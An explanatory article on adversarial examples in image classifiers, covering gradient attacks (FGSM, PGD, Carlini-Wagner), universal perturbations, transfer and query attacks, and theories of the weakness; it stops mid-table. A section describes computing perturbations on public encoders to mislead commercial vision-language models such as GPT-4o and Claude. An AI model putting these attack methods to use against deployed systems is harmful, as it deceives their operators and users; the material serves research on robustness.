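# Adversarial examples in image classifiers: digital perturbations, physical patches, the comparison with human illusions, and the limits of defences

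## What is an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although its true class has not changed. For an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, the input is a photograph or a scene in front of a camera. For example, a person would still immediately recognise the cat in an altered picture, but the classifier labels it a dog. The alteration may be a shift in brightness too faint to notice, a printed sticker next to the object, or a new colouring or shape for the object itself.

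Security researchers studied adversarial examples in spam filtering from 2004, and work on them in deep networks for image recognition began in 2013. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons to study them: to defend against real attackers, to find a system's worst case by imagining an attacker, and to measure how far machine vision remains from human vision.

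Researchers have not agreed on a single definition. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example broadly, as any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. Much of the technical literature uses the term only for an image made by slightly changing one that the model had classified correctly. The definition given above lies between these two, because it allows a large, visible change as long as the right answer stays the same.

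### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a grid of numbers. Each pixel of a colour picture has three of them, for red, green and blue, which run from 0 to 255 in the file and which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. A classifier is a function that takes all these numbers and returns one raw score, or logit, for each class. A formula named softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities:

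p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If the logits for cat, dog and frog are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, softmax converts them to probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and the classifier labels the image "cat". Papers often report the top probability as the model's "confidence", though the label can be wrong even when this probability is high.

Many layers of simple arithmetic turn the pixels into logits, using millions of adjustable multipliers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of error that is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.66, or about 0.42, if the picture shows a cat, and about 2.3 if it shows a frog. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change, and each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. Training repeatedly computes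 the gradient with respect to the weights and changes them slightly to lower the loss. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows how to change each pixel slightly to raise the loss. Most attacks on images start from this calculation.

Most research in this field uses two families of network. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, so the same filter responds to an edge or a texture wherever it occurs. Later layers combine these responses over wider areas, and the last layer produces the logits. A vision transformer cuts the image into square tiles and represents each tile as a list of numbers. Every layer updates each list with a weighted mixture of all the others, so distant parts of the image can affect one another from the first layer. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated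 Perturbations?* (2026) uses ResNet-50 as its convolutional network for large photographs and ViT-B/16 as its transformer, both of which are commonly tested.

The test images come mostly from two public collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes CIFAR-10 as a set of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories of common objects, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes and more than a million training photographs at far higher resolution. Attacks on pictures of that size take a lot of computing, so *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* tests on only a subset of ImageNet. Early papers often also use MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits.

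### The size of a change

Researchers measure the size of a perturbation with mathematical norms. For example, if an attacker changes an image with three values from 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80 to 0.53, 0.16 and 0.80, the individual changes are 0.03, −0.04 and 0. The L-infinity norm is the largest change, ignoring the sign, which here is 0.04. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the summed squares, which here is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. A limit on the L-infinity norm lets an attacker change every pixel, but none of them by much, while a limit on the L2 norm lets the attacker choose between slight changes everywhere and larger ones in a few places.

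The limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. The most common are L-infinity budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, which let each colour value change by at most about 3% and 1.6% of its full range, respectively. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy justified measuring changes this way in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They argued that an 8-bit image file discards all detail finer than 1/255, so a classifier has no good reason to react to a smaller change. The budgets now in use are several times larger, and Gilmer and colleagues note that later papers usually allow perturbations that people can see.

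Perturbation budgets in different norms cannot be compared directly. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 1.74. The usual L2 budget for the same images is 0.5, which allows a much weaker attack.

With a budget fixed, two scores describe a model. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly. For robust accuracy, write x for an image, c* for its correct class and δ for the perturbation. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) counts an attack as a success when

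argmax_c p(c | x + δ) ≠ c*  and  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

that is, when the most probable class is no longer the right one and the change is within the budget. Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no such δ exists. Nobody can try every δ, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that survive. The count is an upper bound, because a better attack may bring it down later.

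In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected the clean and robust accuracy of 186 adversarially trained networks, which learn from attacked images, from the public leaderboard RobustBench. The most robust of them on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 93.6% of the 10,000 test images when they were unaltered, and 75.28% after a standard set of four attacks on each at 8/255. The best standard network in the comparison scored 99.5% on clean images.

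### Threat models

A robustness figure means little without a threat model, the set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues argue that a claim of robustness without one is either unfalsifiable or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could replace the picture.

The goal may be loose or exact. An untargeted attack on a picture of a cat succeeds with any label other than "cat", while a targeted attack succeeds only with the one the attacker chose, say "dog". (In the older security literature the same words can mean something else. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, use "targeted" for an attack on particular samples and speak of "error-specific" attacks where image researchers say "targeted".)

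A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights, but may be able to submit images and see the labels or probabilities the model returns. They can also train a substitute model and attack that, since images that fool the substitute may also fool the real model. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing defences against white-box attackers. They follow a principle cryptographers have used since the nineteenth century, which is to assume the enemy knows how the system works and keep secret only something easy to replace, such as a key.

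What the attacker may change makes the largest practical difference:

- A faint perturbation may cover the whole image, but the budget holds each pixel close to its original value. The attacker needs control of the digital file.
- An adversarial patch occupies a confined region, inside which the pixels may take any value. Anyone can see it, and the L-infinity budget does not apply to it. The limit is on its area.
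- In a physical attack the attacker alters an object or a scene before the camera records it. Distance, lighting and the camera then decide which pixel values reach the model, and the attacker can only try to anticipate them.

Most published work concerns faint perturbations, but Gilmer and colleagues object that few real attackers would limit themselves to these. They give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get it past an automated copyright filter. The viewers want the stream to get through and will tolerate odd cropping or a thick border, so the attacker has no reason to make the change invisible. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets, which cap the size of a perturbation, are a highly limited model of real threats. They defend them as a minimum test, since a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against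 less restricted attackers too. This is a judgement, not a proven result, but it seems reasonable. However, a good score at a budget of 8/255 is no evidence that a model will withstand a sticker.

### From spam filters to photographs

The first attacks of this kind targeted spam filters rather than images. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied filters that added up a weight for each word in a message. Spammers could get past them by misspelling a few words typical of spam or adding some typical of legitimate email, and the message stayed readable. For some years researchers hoped that more complex, nonlinear classifiers would be safer. Šrndić and Laskov reported in 2013 that their most aggressive attack had fooled a nonlinear malware detector on only 0.025% of malicious files.

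Biggio and Roli point out that the attack had been designed for linear classifiers. In the same year, their own group tested an attack that follows the gradient of the target classifier. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) began with handwritten digits in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper that went online four years later. They altered a "3" step by step until a simple linear classifier labelled it a "7", though the result only weakly resembled a 7. They then attacked a detector of malicious PDF files, where they could add keywords to a file but not remove any. Five to ten additions were nearly always enough to evade the linear version. An attacker without access to the detector did almost as well by training a substitute on 100 files. Small neural networks were harder to evade at first, because their gradient was close to zero in many places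 and gave the attack no direction. The researchers got around this by adding a term that drew the altered file towards typical harmless ones.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave adversarial examples their name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. According to Biggio and Roli, the team wanted to understand what deep networks learn, so they searched for the smallest change, in the L2 norm, that would give an image a different label of their choice. They expected meaningful changes, such as a different background or an object with altered structure, but the changes were almost invisible. They found one for every image they sampled, on every network they studied. They made AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet network, label a random selection of correctly classified photographs as ostriches, with an average distortion of 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two of the 255 brightness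 steps.

The researchers were even more surprised that the altered images also misled networks other than the one they had attacked. They tested this by splitting the MNIST training digits into two halves and training a network on each. Digits altered just enough to fool the first network every time produced a 5.9% error rate in the second, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When the researchers scaled the alterations up to a strength of 0.1, the second network misclassified 43% of the digits, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that strength. The two networks shared no training images, so the weakness could not be an accident of one training set.

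### Ordinary errors, noise and fooling images

A test set measures how often a classifier makes mistakes on unaltered images, so its error rate does not reflect adversarial examples. In experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, one small network classified all of its training digits correctly and misclassified 1.64% of new ones. Distorting the training digits by an average of 0.058 was enough to make the network misclassify all of them.

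Sensor noise, blur and fog also change an image's pixels, but nobody chooses those changes to make the model fail. On the same network, random noise of strength 0.1, nearly twice as strong as the adversarial distortion, caused no errors on the training digits, and noise of strength 0.3 caused errors on 5% of them. Testing with random disturbances can therefore miss adversarial examples altogether. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one in a billion random cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure. An attacker instead searches for failures directly.

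Fooling images also differ from adversarial examples, because they have no correct label for the model to keep, so robust accuracy cannot measure errors on them. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced pictures that people could not recognise as anything, some of them resembling television static, yet networks assigned them to familiar classes with 99.99% confidence. Such false alarms on meaningless input can occur without a careful search. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 1,000 samples of random noise to a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and the network gave some class a probability above one half for 93.4% of them.

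## How are the changes to an image computed?

For a linear classifier with two classes, a few lines of algebra give the exact change that does the most damage within a given size limit. Attacks on deep networks use the gradient to approximate the same calculation.

### A linear classifier

Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs. It multiplies each input value x_i by a weight w_i and adds up the results, together with a constant b:

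s = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_n x_n + b

A positive score s means "cat". The formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is softmax for two classes, turns s into the probability of a cat.

A perturbation δ changes the score by the sum of all the products w_i δ_i. An L-infinity budget lets each δ_i lie anywhere between −ε and +ε, whatever happens to the other values. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker therefore moves every value by the full ε against the sign of its weight:

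δ_i = −ε sign(w_i)

Each product is then −ε|w_i|. If m is the average size of the weights, ignoring their signs, the score falls by εmn.

Many ImageNet networks take photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. With an average weight of 0.001 and a budget of 4/255, or about 0.0157, the score falls by 0.0157 × 0.001 × 150,528 = 2.36. An image that scored +1 now scores −1.36. The classifier's probability for "cat" falls from 0.73 to 0.20, so it labels the image "dog", although no value has changed by more than four brightness steps.

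Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by ε, most of the products cancel out. The typical change in the score (its standard deviation) is ε times the square root of the summed squared weights, or εm√n when all the weights are the same size. That is about 0.006 here, so the score moves from 1 to roughly 1.006 or 0.994. The worst-case change is larger by a factor of εmn / εm√n = √n, which is 388 for n = 150,528. This factor is smaller if the weights differ in size, and is about 0.8√n, or 310, for weights that follow a bell curve around zero.

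Goodfellow and colleagues tested the signed perturbation on a linear model that separated handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits, and 99% of them after every pixel was shifted by 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. This shift is far larger than the one in the cat example, partly because each digit image has only 784 pixels across which small effects can add up. People can still read the altered digits because each pixel is essentially either ink or blank paper.

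### One step along the gradient

The loss of a deep network does not follow a straight line as the pixels change, but over a short distance a straight line is a fair approximation. If g is the gradient of the loss L with respect to the pixels of image x, whose correct label is y, then

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + Σ g_i δ_i

The last term has the same form as the change in the linear score, with slopes in place of weights. The same reasoning therefore gives the best perturbation within the budget, now with a plus sign because the attacker wants to raise the loss:

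δ = ε sign(g)

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient calculation, which takes about as much computation as one training step on one image. Because the formula uses only the sign of each slope, a pixel value with a tiny slope moves as far as one with a steep slope. Under an L2 budget, where a large change to one value leaves less for the others, the best step is proportional to the gradient itself.

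For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen wrong label t and changes the pixels to reduce it instead. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives this as x′ = x − ε sign(∇L(x, t)), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels.

The best-known adversarial example comes from this method. Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph that GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They added a signed pattern with ε = 0.007, which is about one brightness step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet rescales the pixel values. The picture looked the same, but the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

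The method also worked on whole test sets. With ε = 0.25, it made a maxout network (a type of deep network) misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A convolutional version misclassified 87.15% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.1, though the researchers had rescaled those images, so this ε is not a tenth of the brightness range.

A single step is a crude attack. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that single-step attacks produce error rates of around 63% to 69% on ImageNet for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness steps. Making the budget sixteen times larger adds at most about six percentage points, probably because the gradient describes the loss only near the original image, and a long step in that direction can overshoot the places where the loss is highest.

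### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent recomputes the gradient after every small step. It works as follows:

1. Add a random number between −ε and +ε to every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the altered image.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of its slope's sign.
4. Project the result back into the budget: any value more than ε from the original returns to the nearest allowed value, and any value outside the valid brightness range returns to that range.
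5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

As a formula, steps 2 to 4 are

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α sign(∇L(x_t, y)) )

where Π stands for the projection. (The attacker climbs the loss, but the method keeps the word "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

For example, a pixel with a value of 100 and a budget of 8 brightness levels may end anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and its slope stays positive, steps of 2 take it to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection brings 109 back to 108. If the slope then turns negative because other pixels have changed, the next step moves the value to 106. A single-step attack cannot make such corrections.

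In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their training images with ten steps of 2/255, keeping each pixel value within 8/255 of its original. Ten such steps can move a value from one end of that range to the other, so the random start does not limit where it can finish.

The attack starts at a random point because the loss has many separate peaks, and an attack that always starts at the original image can get stuck on a low one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much the starting point matters by running the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five test images until the loss stopped rising. The runs ended at different perturbations, about as far apart as randomly chosen ones, but with very similar losses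 and no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that their search could not rule out a few isolated, much higher peaks.

The extra steps make the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under projected gradient descent with seven steps, and 45.8% with twenty. The gap is wider on standard networks. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs at 16/255. The one-step attack succeeded on 49.2% of them, and a ten-step attack without a random start succeeded on 99.6%.

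### The smallest change that works

Projected gradient descent searches for the change that gives the highest loss within a fixed size limit. An attacker can also choose a wrong label and search for the smallest change that produces it. Szegedy and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the squared L2 distance from the original image and the loss for the target label, trying different weightings until they found the closest image that the classifier gave that label.

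The gradient of the loss in that sum can vanish, because softmax saturates. In the earlier example, the logits for cat, dog and frog were 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. If the network multiplied all of them by 100, the label would stay the same, but the probability of a dog would fall from 0.24 to about 10⁻⁴⁴. The loss for "cat" and its gradient would then both be zero to within the computer's precision, so an untargeted attack would have no direction to follow.

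A defence called defensive distillation had much the same effect. The defender trains a network with its logits divided by a constant, the temperature, before softmax, then removes the division when the network is in use. The logits become very large, and the attacks available at the time failed. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) reported that the defence had cut those attacks' success rate from 95% to 0.5%.

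Carlini and Wagner replaced the loss with a margin between logits. For a target label t, *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks* (2018) gives the objective as

f(x′) = max( max_(i≠t) Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

where Z_i is the logit of class i. The inner part is the lead of the strongest other class over the target. In the example, with "dog" as the target, the lead is 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0. It falls to zero when the two classes tie, and becomes negative once "dog" is ahead. The constant κ sets how far ahead the target must be before the attack stops pushing. With κ = 0, a bare win is enough. The attack minimises

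‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′)

where c balances a small change against a successful one.

This objective avoids saturation because logits do not flatten out as probabilities do. It also stops rewarding extra confidence once the target class leads by κ, so the attack then works only on shrinking the perturbation. To keep pixels within the brightness limits, the attack writes each value as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for every v, and adjusts v freely. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) explains that the L-infinity version needs a different distance term because that norm penalises only the largest change. The L-infinity version instead sets a threshold for all changes and lowers it round by round.

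Carlini and Wagner made networks output their chosen labels on 100% of images, with and without defensive distillation. On ImageNet, they could make the Inception v3 network misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Their new objective may not have been necessary to defeat distillation, since *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that much simpler attacks, including a targeted form of the gradient sign method, also defeat it. This is plausible, because the loss for a wrong target label remains steep even when the network gives the right label a probability close to 1.

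Researchers now often combine the margin with projected gradient descent. Bartoldson and colleagues tested their networks with 40 steps of this combined attack. This test takes much less computing than AutoAttack, the set of four attacks used for the RobustBench scores, and its accuracies tend to be only about 1% higher.

### One perturbation for many images

All of these attacks compute a new perturbation for every image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) searched for a single pattern that changes the classifier's label for most images when added to them.

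Their algorithm starts with a blank pattern and goes through a set of training photographs. If the current pattern already changes a photograph's label, the algorithm moves on to the next one. Otherwise it finds the smallest extra change that pushes this photograph into another class, adds it to the pattern, and projects the pattern back into the budget. It goes through the set several times, until the pattern changes the labels of a chosen share of the photographs.

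The researchers computed the patterns from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, about ten per class, and let each value change by up to 10 brightness steps. They tested the patterns on 50,000 other photographs. Across six networks, the patterns changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of these photographs, including some that the network had already got wrong. A pattern computed from only 500 photographs, one for every two classes, still changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels.

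A change of 10 steps is about 4% of the brightness range, two and a half times the usual limit for ImageNet. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) notes that such a change is often faintly visible to people, which is why the researchers called their patterns "quasi-imperceptible".

GoogLeNet assigned most of the altered photographs to a few of the 1,000 possible labels, although the algorithm did not specify these labels as targets. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that these dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images. The patterns also worked on other networks. A pattern computed on VGG-19 changed at least 53% of the labels on each of the other five networks.

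### Attacks without the weights

A perturbation computed on a substitute may transfer to the real model, and how often it does depends heavily on the method. Wang and colleagues ran more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same conditions. They computed most of the perturbations on ResNet-50 and tested them on other networks, including the transformers ViT and Swin. The table shows the percentage of images that each network misclassified under each of five untargeted attacks.

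| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signed step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Ten signed steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 15.7 | 7.5 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 28.1 | 14.5 |
| MEF | 99.3 | 95.3 | 88.3 | 68.4 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 96.3 | 90.6 |

Ten plain steps fool ResNet-50 almost every time, but they transfer worse than a single step to every other standard network in the benchmark. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the perturbation exploits details that only the substitute network has. Momentum reduces the problem by adding a share of the earlier gradients to each new one, which steadies the direction. MEF searches for perturbations that keep the loss high even when the image changes slightly. OPS computes its gradients under many random transformations and small disturbances, much as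 attacks on printed objects average over viewing conditions.

Attacking several substitute models at once also helps. When Wang and colleagues attacked four convolutional networks together, with momentum, the success rate rose from 14.5% to 32.2% on ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% on Swin.

Targeted attacks transfer much less reliably than untargeted ones. OPS made ViT misclassify 90.6% of the images but produced the attacker's chosen label on only 13.0%. The best targeted method in the same category reached 41.5% on ViT and 0.2% on an adversarially trained network. Robust networks also resist some transferred untargeted attacks. Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 86.0% of attack images computed on a standard copy, compared with 87.3% of unaltered images.

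The benchmark's high success rates are for a budget of 16/255, four times the usual one for ImageNet. Many of the stronger methods also compute gradients for numerous copies of each image, which takes far more computation. Wang and colleagues found that several newer methods do worse than older ones that the original papers had left out of their comparisons. Some studies also test perturbations with unrounded pixel values, although a real attacker would usually have to round them to save the image as a file.

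Instead of relying on a substitute, an attacker can send the real model many slightly different images and learn from its answers. How this works depends on what the model returns:

- Score-based attacks use the probabilities or logits. The attacker raises one pixel value slightly, then lowers it, and the difference between the two scores gives an estimate of that pixel's slope. Doing this for every value of a 224 by 224 photograph would take 301,056 queries for a single gradient, so practical attacks estimate slopes for only some values or along random directions. Zeroth Order Optimization, which Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) list in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, is an attack of this kind.
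- Decision-based attacks need only the label. Boundary Attack, also on their list, starts from an image that the model already labels wrongly, such as a photograph of a dog when the original shows a cat. It takes small random steps towards the original and keeps only those that leave the label wrong. The image gradually comes to look like the cat while the model goes on labelling it "dog".

Query attacks adapt to the real model, so they do not depend on a good substitute model. However, the real model's operator can count, limit or charge for queries.

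### Transfer to large vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about a picture in ordinary text. They usually contain an image encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model, which writes an answer from these numbers and the question. Companies keep the weights of their commercial models secret, but attackers can compute perturbations on public encoders such as CLIP, which is trained to give matching pictures and captions similar numbers. The attacker can change the picture so that its numbers move towards those of a different object, instead of raising the loss for a label.

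*ADVEDM* (2025) tested two such attacks, designed against the vision-language models that control robots and similar systems. The researchers altered 100 photographs of everyday scenes, running 30 steps at a budget of 16/255 on four public encoders together, three of them versions of CLIP. They then showed the results to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. Compared with tests where the attacker knew part of the target model, success rates were about 20% lower for one attack and 30% lower for the other. The researchers still considered both attacks notably effective.

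Other evidence is more limited. *One Object, Multiple Lies* (2025) used the public model Florence-2 to compute perturbations that turned "cat" into "dog", and GPT-4V then described the cats as dogs. The paper presents this as a small preliminary test and gives examples instead of a success rate, so it shows only that such transfer can happen. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) cites a 2025 preprint whose title claims a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

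These percentages are harder to compare than those for classifiers. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, but a model that answers in sentences may mention both the real object and the false one, and each research team has to decide whether that counts as a successful attack. The tested models also date from 2023 to early 2025, so the results do not show how well the same attacks would work on later models.

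## Why do image classifiers have this weakness?

The algebra for a linear classifier shows how small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that this largely explains adversarial examples in deep networks too. But Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that less linear classifiers are no more robust. The algebra also doesn't explain why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit, or why independently trained networks make the same mistakes. Researchers have looked for explanations in the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the training data, and the way networks store information.

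### Errors in high-dimensional spaces

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the geometric explanation on an artificial task. Their data were points on two spheres in 500-dimensional space, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a network on 50 million points to tell which sphere a point was on, and it then classified 20 million new points without error.

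The researchers attacked this network with projected gradient descent, moving the point back onto its own sphere after every step so that its true class could not change. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the experiment in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

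The number of dimensions matters because it changes where most of a sphere's surface lies. Any axis through the centre of a sphere defines two poles and an equator. On a 500-dimensional sphere of radius 1, the height of a random point above or below the equator has a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045, so nearly all of the surface is close to the equator. If a classifier gets 1% of the surface wrong, the errors are as far as possible from the other points when they form a single cap around one pole. Even then, the cap reaches down to a height of about 0.10, so a typical point near the equator is only about 0.10 from an error.

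Gilmer and colleagues proved that no other arrangement of the errors would keep them farther away on average. If a classifier has an error rate μ on a sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ gives the number of standard deviations below which a given share of a bell curve lies. For μ = 1% and n = 500, this is 2.33/22.4 = 0.10. Doubling the distance would require an error rate below two in a million. The bound holds for any classifier, and the networks that the researchers trained came close to it.

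The bound doesn't make adversarial examples inevitable, because it only concerns classifiers that make some errors. With unlimited training data, a simpler network whose class boundary is always an ellipsoid solved the task perfectly and had no adversarial examples. When the researchers trained it on only a million points, it still made no errors on random test points, but most of its 500 coefficients were wrong and it had adversarial examples. When they started the network from a perfect solution and continued training, the average loss fell further, but within 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which a few rare errors hardly affect.

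*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another classifier that solves the sphere task robustly. It links any two points that are closer together than a set threshold. Random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, and those on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart. A threshold just above 1.41 therefore links the inner points to one another and leaves the outer points isolated. Moving a point slightly doesn't change this pattern.

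It is also unclear how far the result applies to photographs, which are not spread evenly over a sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the sphere bound as a warning about geometry and concludes that the bound on its own probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

### Random noise and the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied similar geometry to real images. Nobody knows the exact distribution of photographs, but the distribution of noisy copies of one photograph is known, because the researcher chooses the noise. If a linear classifier mislabels a share μ of the copies when the noise has standard deviation σ per pixel value, the L2 distance from the original to the nearest error is exactly

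d = σ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

For example, if σ is 0.1 and the classifier mislabels 1% of the copies, the nearest error is 0.23 away. On CIFAR-10, the noisy copies are typically 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 away, or 24 times as far. Even at an error rate of one in a million, the nearest error would be 0.48 away, just within the usual L2 budget of 0.5.

Ford and colleagues tested whether deep networks follow the same rule. For images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found the noise level at which a network mislabelled 1% of the noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance was close to what the linear formula predicts. The largest departures came from an adversarially trained network, whose errors were farther away than predicted. A network mistook 0.1% of the noisy copies of one panda photograph for a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that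 the nearest "poodle" error would be at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an untargeted attack made the network label the panda an indri, a kind of lemur, at a distance of 0.024.

These results suggest that adversarial examples do not require strangely shaped class boundaries. They also imply that a successful defence should reduce errors under random noise, as adversarial training did for the CIFAR-10 network. But as Ilyas and colleagues note, this explains adversarial examples by way of another weakness, errors on noisy images, without explaining why networks make those errors. It also doesn't explain why two networks should make errors in the same places.

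### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues trace the weakness to patterns in the training data. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number, rescaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. Let y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. The feature is useful if its average product with the label,

E[ y f(x) ],

is clearly positive. To find out whether it remains useful under attack, they take the worst allowed perturbation δ of each image:

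E[ min_δ y f(x + δ) ]

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, calls this second quantity the feature's robust usefulness. A useful feature is non-robust if its robust usefulness is below zero, meaning an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

Suppose two measurements help to tell cats from dogs. The strength of a faint pixel pattern averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05 within each class. A measure of ear shape averages 5 for cats and −5 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 5 within each class. If both follow bell curves within each class, a classifier using only the faint pattern correctly identifies 97.7% of the animals, and one using only ear shape identifies 84.1%. After rescaling, the usefulness of the faint pattern is 0.89 and that of ear shape is 0.71.

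If an attacker can change either measurement by 0.2, the usefulness of the faint pattern falls from 0.89 to −0.89, while the usefulness of ear shape falls only from 0.71 to 0.68. The pattern is therefore non-robust, even though it is more useful than ear shape for classifying ordinary images. If the measurements vary independently, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its average for cats divided by its variance. The weights are 0.1/0.0025 = 40 for the pattern and 5/25 = 0.2 for ear shape, so a typical cat scores 40 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 5 = 5. Lowering the pattern measurement by 0.2 reduces the score to −3, so the classifier labels the cat a dog.

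Ilyas and colleagues analysed a mathematical model of this kind and found that adversarial training makes a classifier act as if the data were more uncertain than they are. In the example, adding 1 to both variances would reduce the pattern's weight from 40 to about 0.1 but leave the weight of ear shape almost unchanged at 0.19. The attack would then barely move the score, but the classifier would lose most of the information in the pattern, its most accurate measurement.

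### Training on images without non-robust features

If this account is right, a network trained on images without useful non-robust features should be more robust. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a new version of the CIFAR-10 training set using a robust network, which they expected to rely mainly on robust features. For each training image, such as a cat, they picked another image at random, such as a ship. They altered the ship in 1,000 small steps until the robust network's last layer before the logits responded to it much as it did to the cat, then labelled the result "cat". Patterns that the robust network ignored still came from the randomly chosen ship, so across the whole set they no longer helped to predict the label.

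The researchers then trained a new network on these images without any attacks and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they built another set of images with a standard network instead of the robust one. The table gives the percentage of test images each network classified correctly.

| Training | Unaltered images | Attack with L2 budget 0.25 | Attack with L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
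| Standard training on the original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
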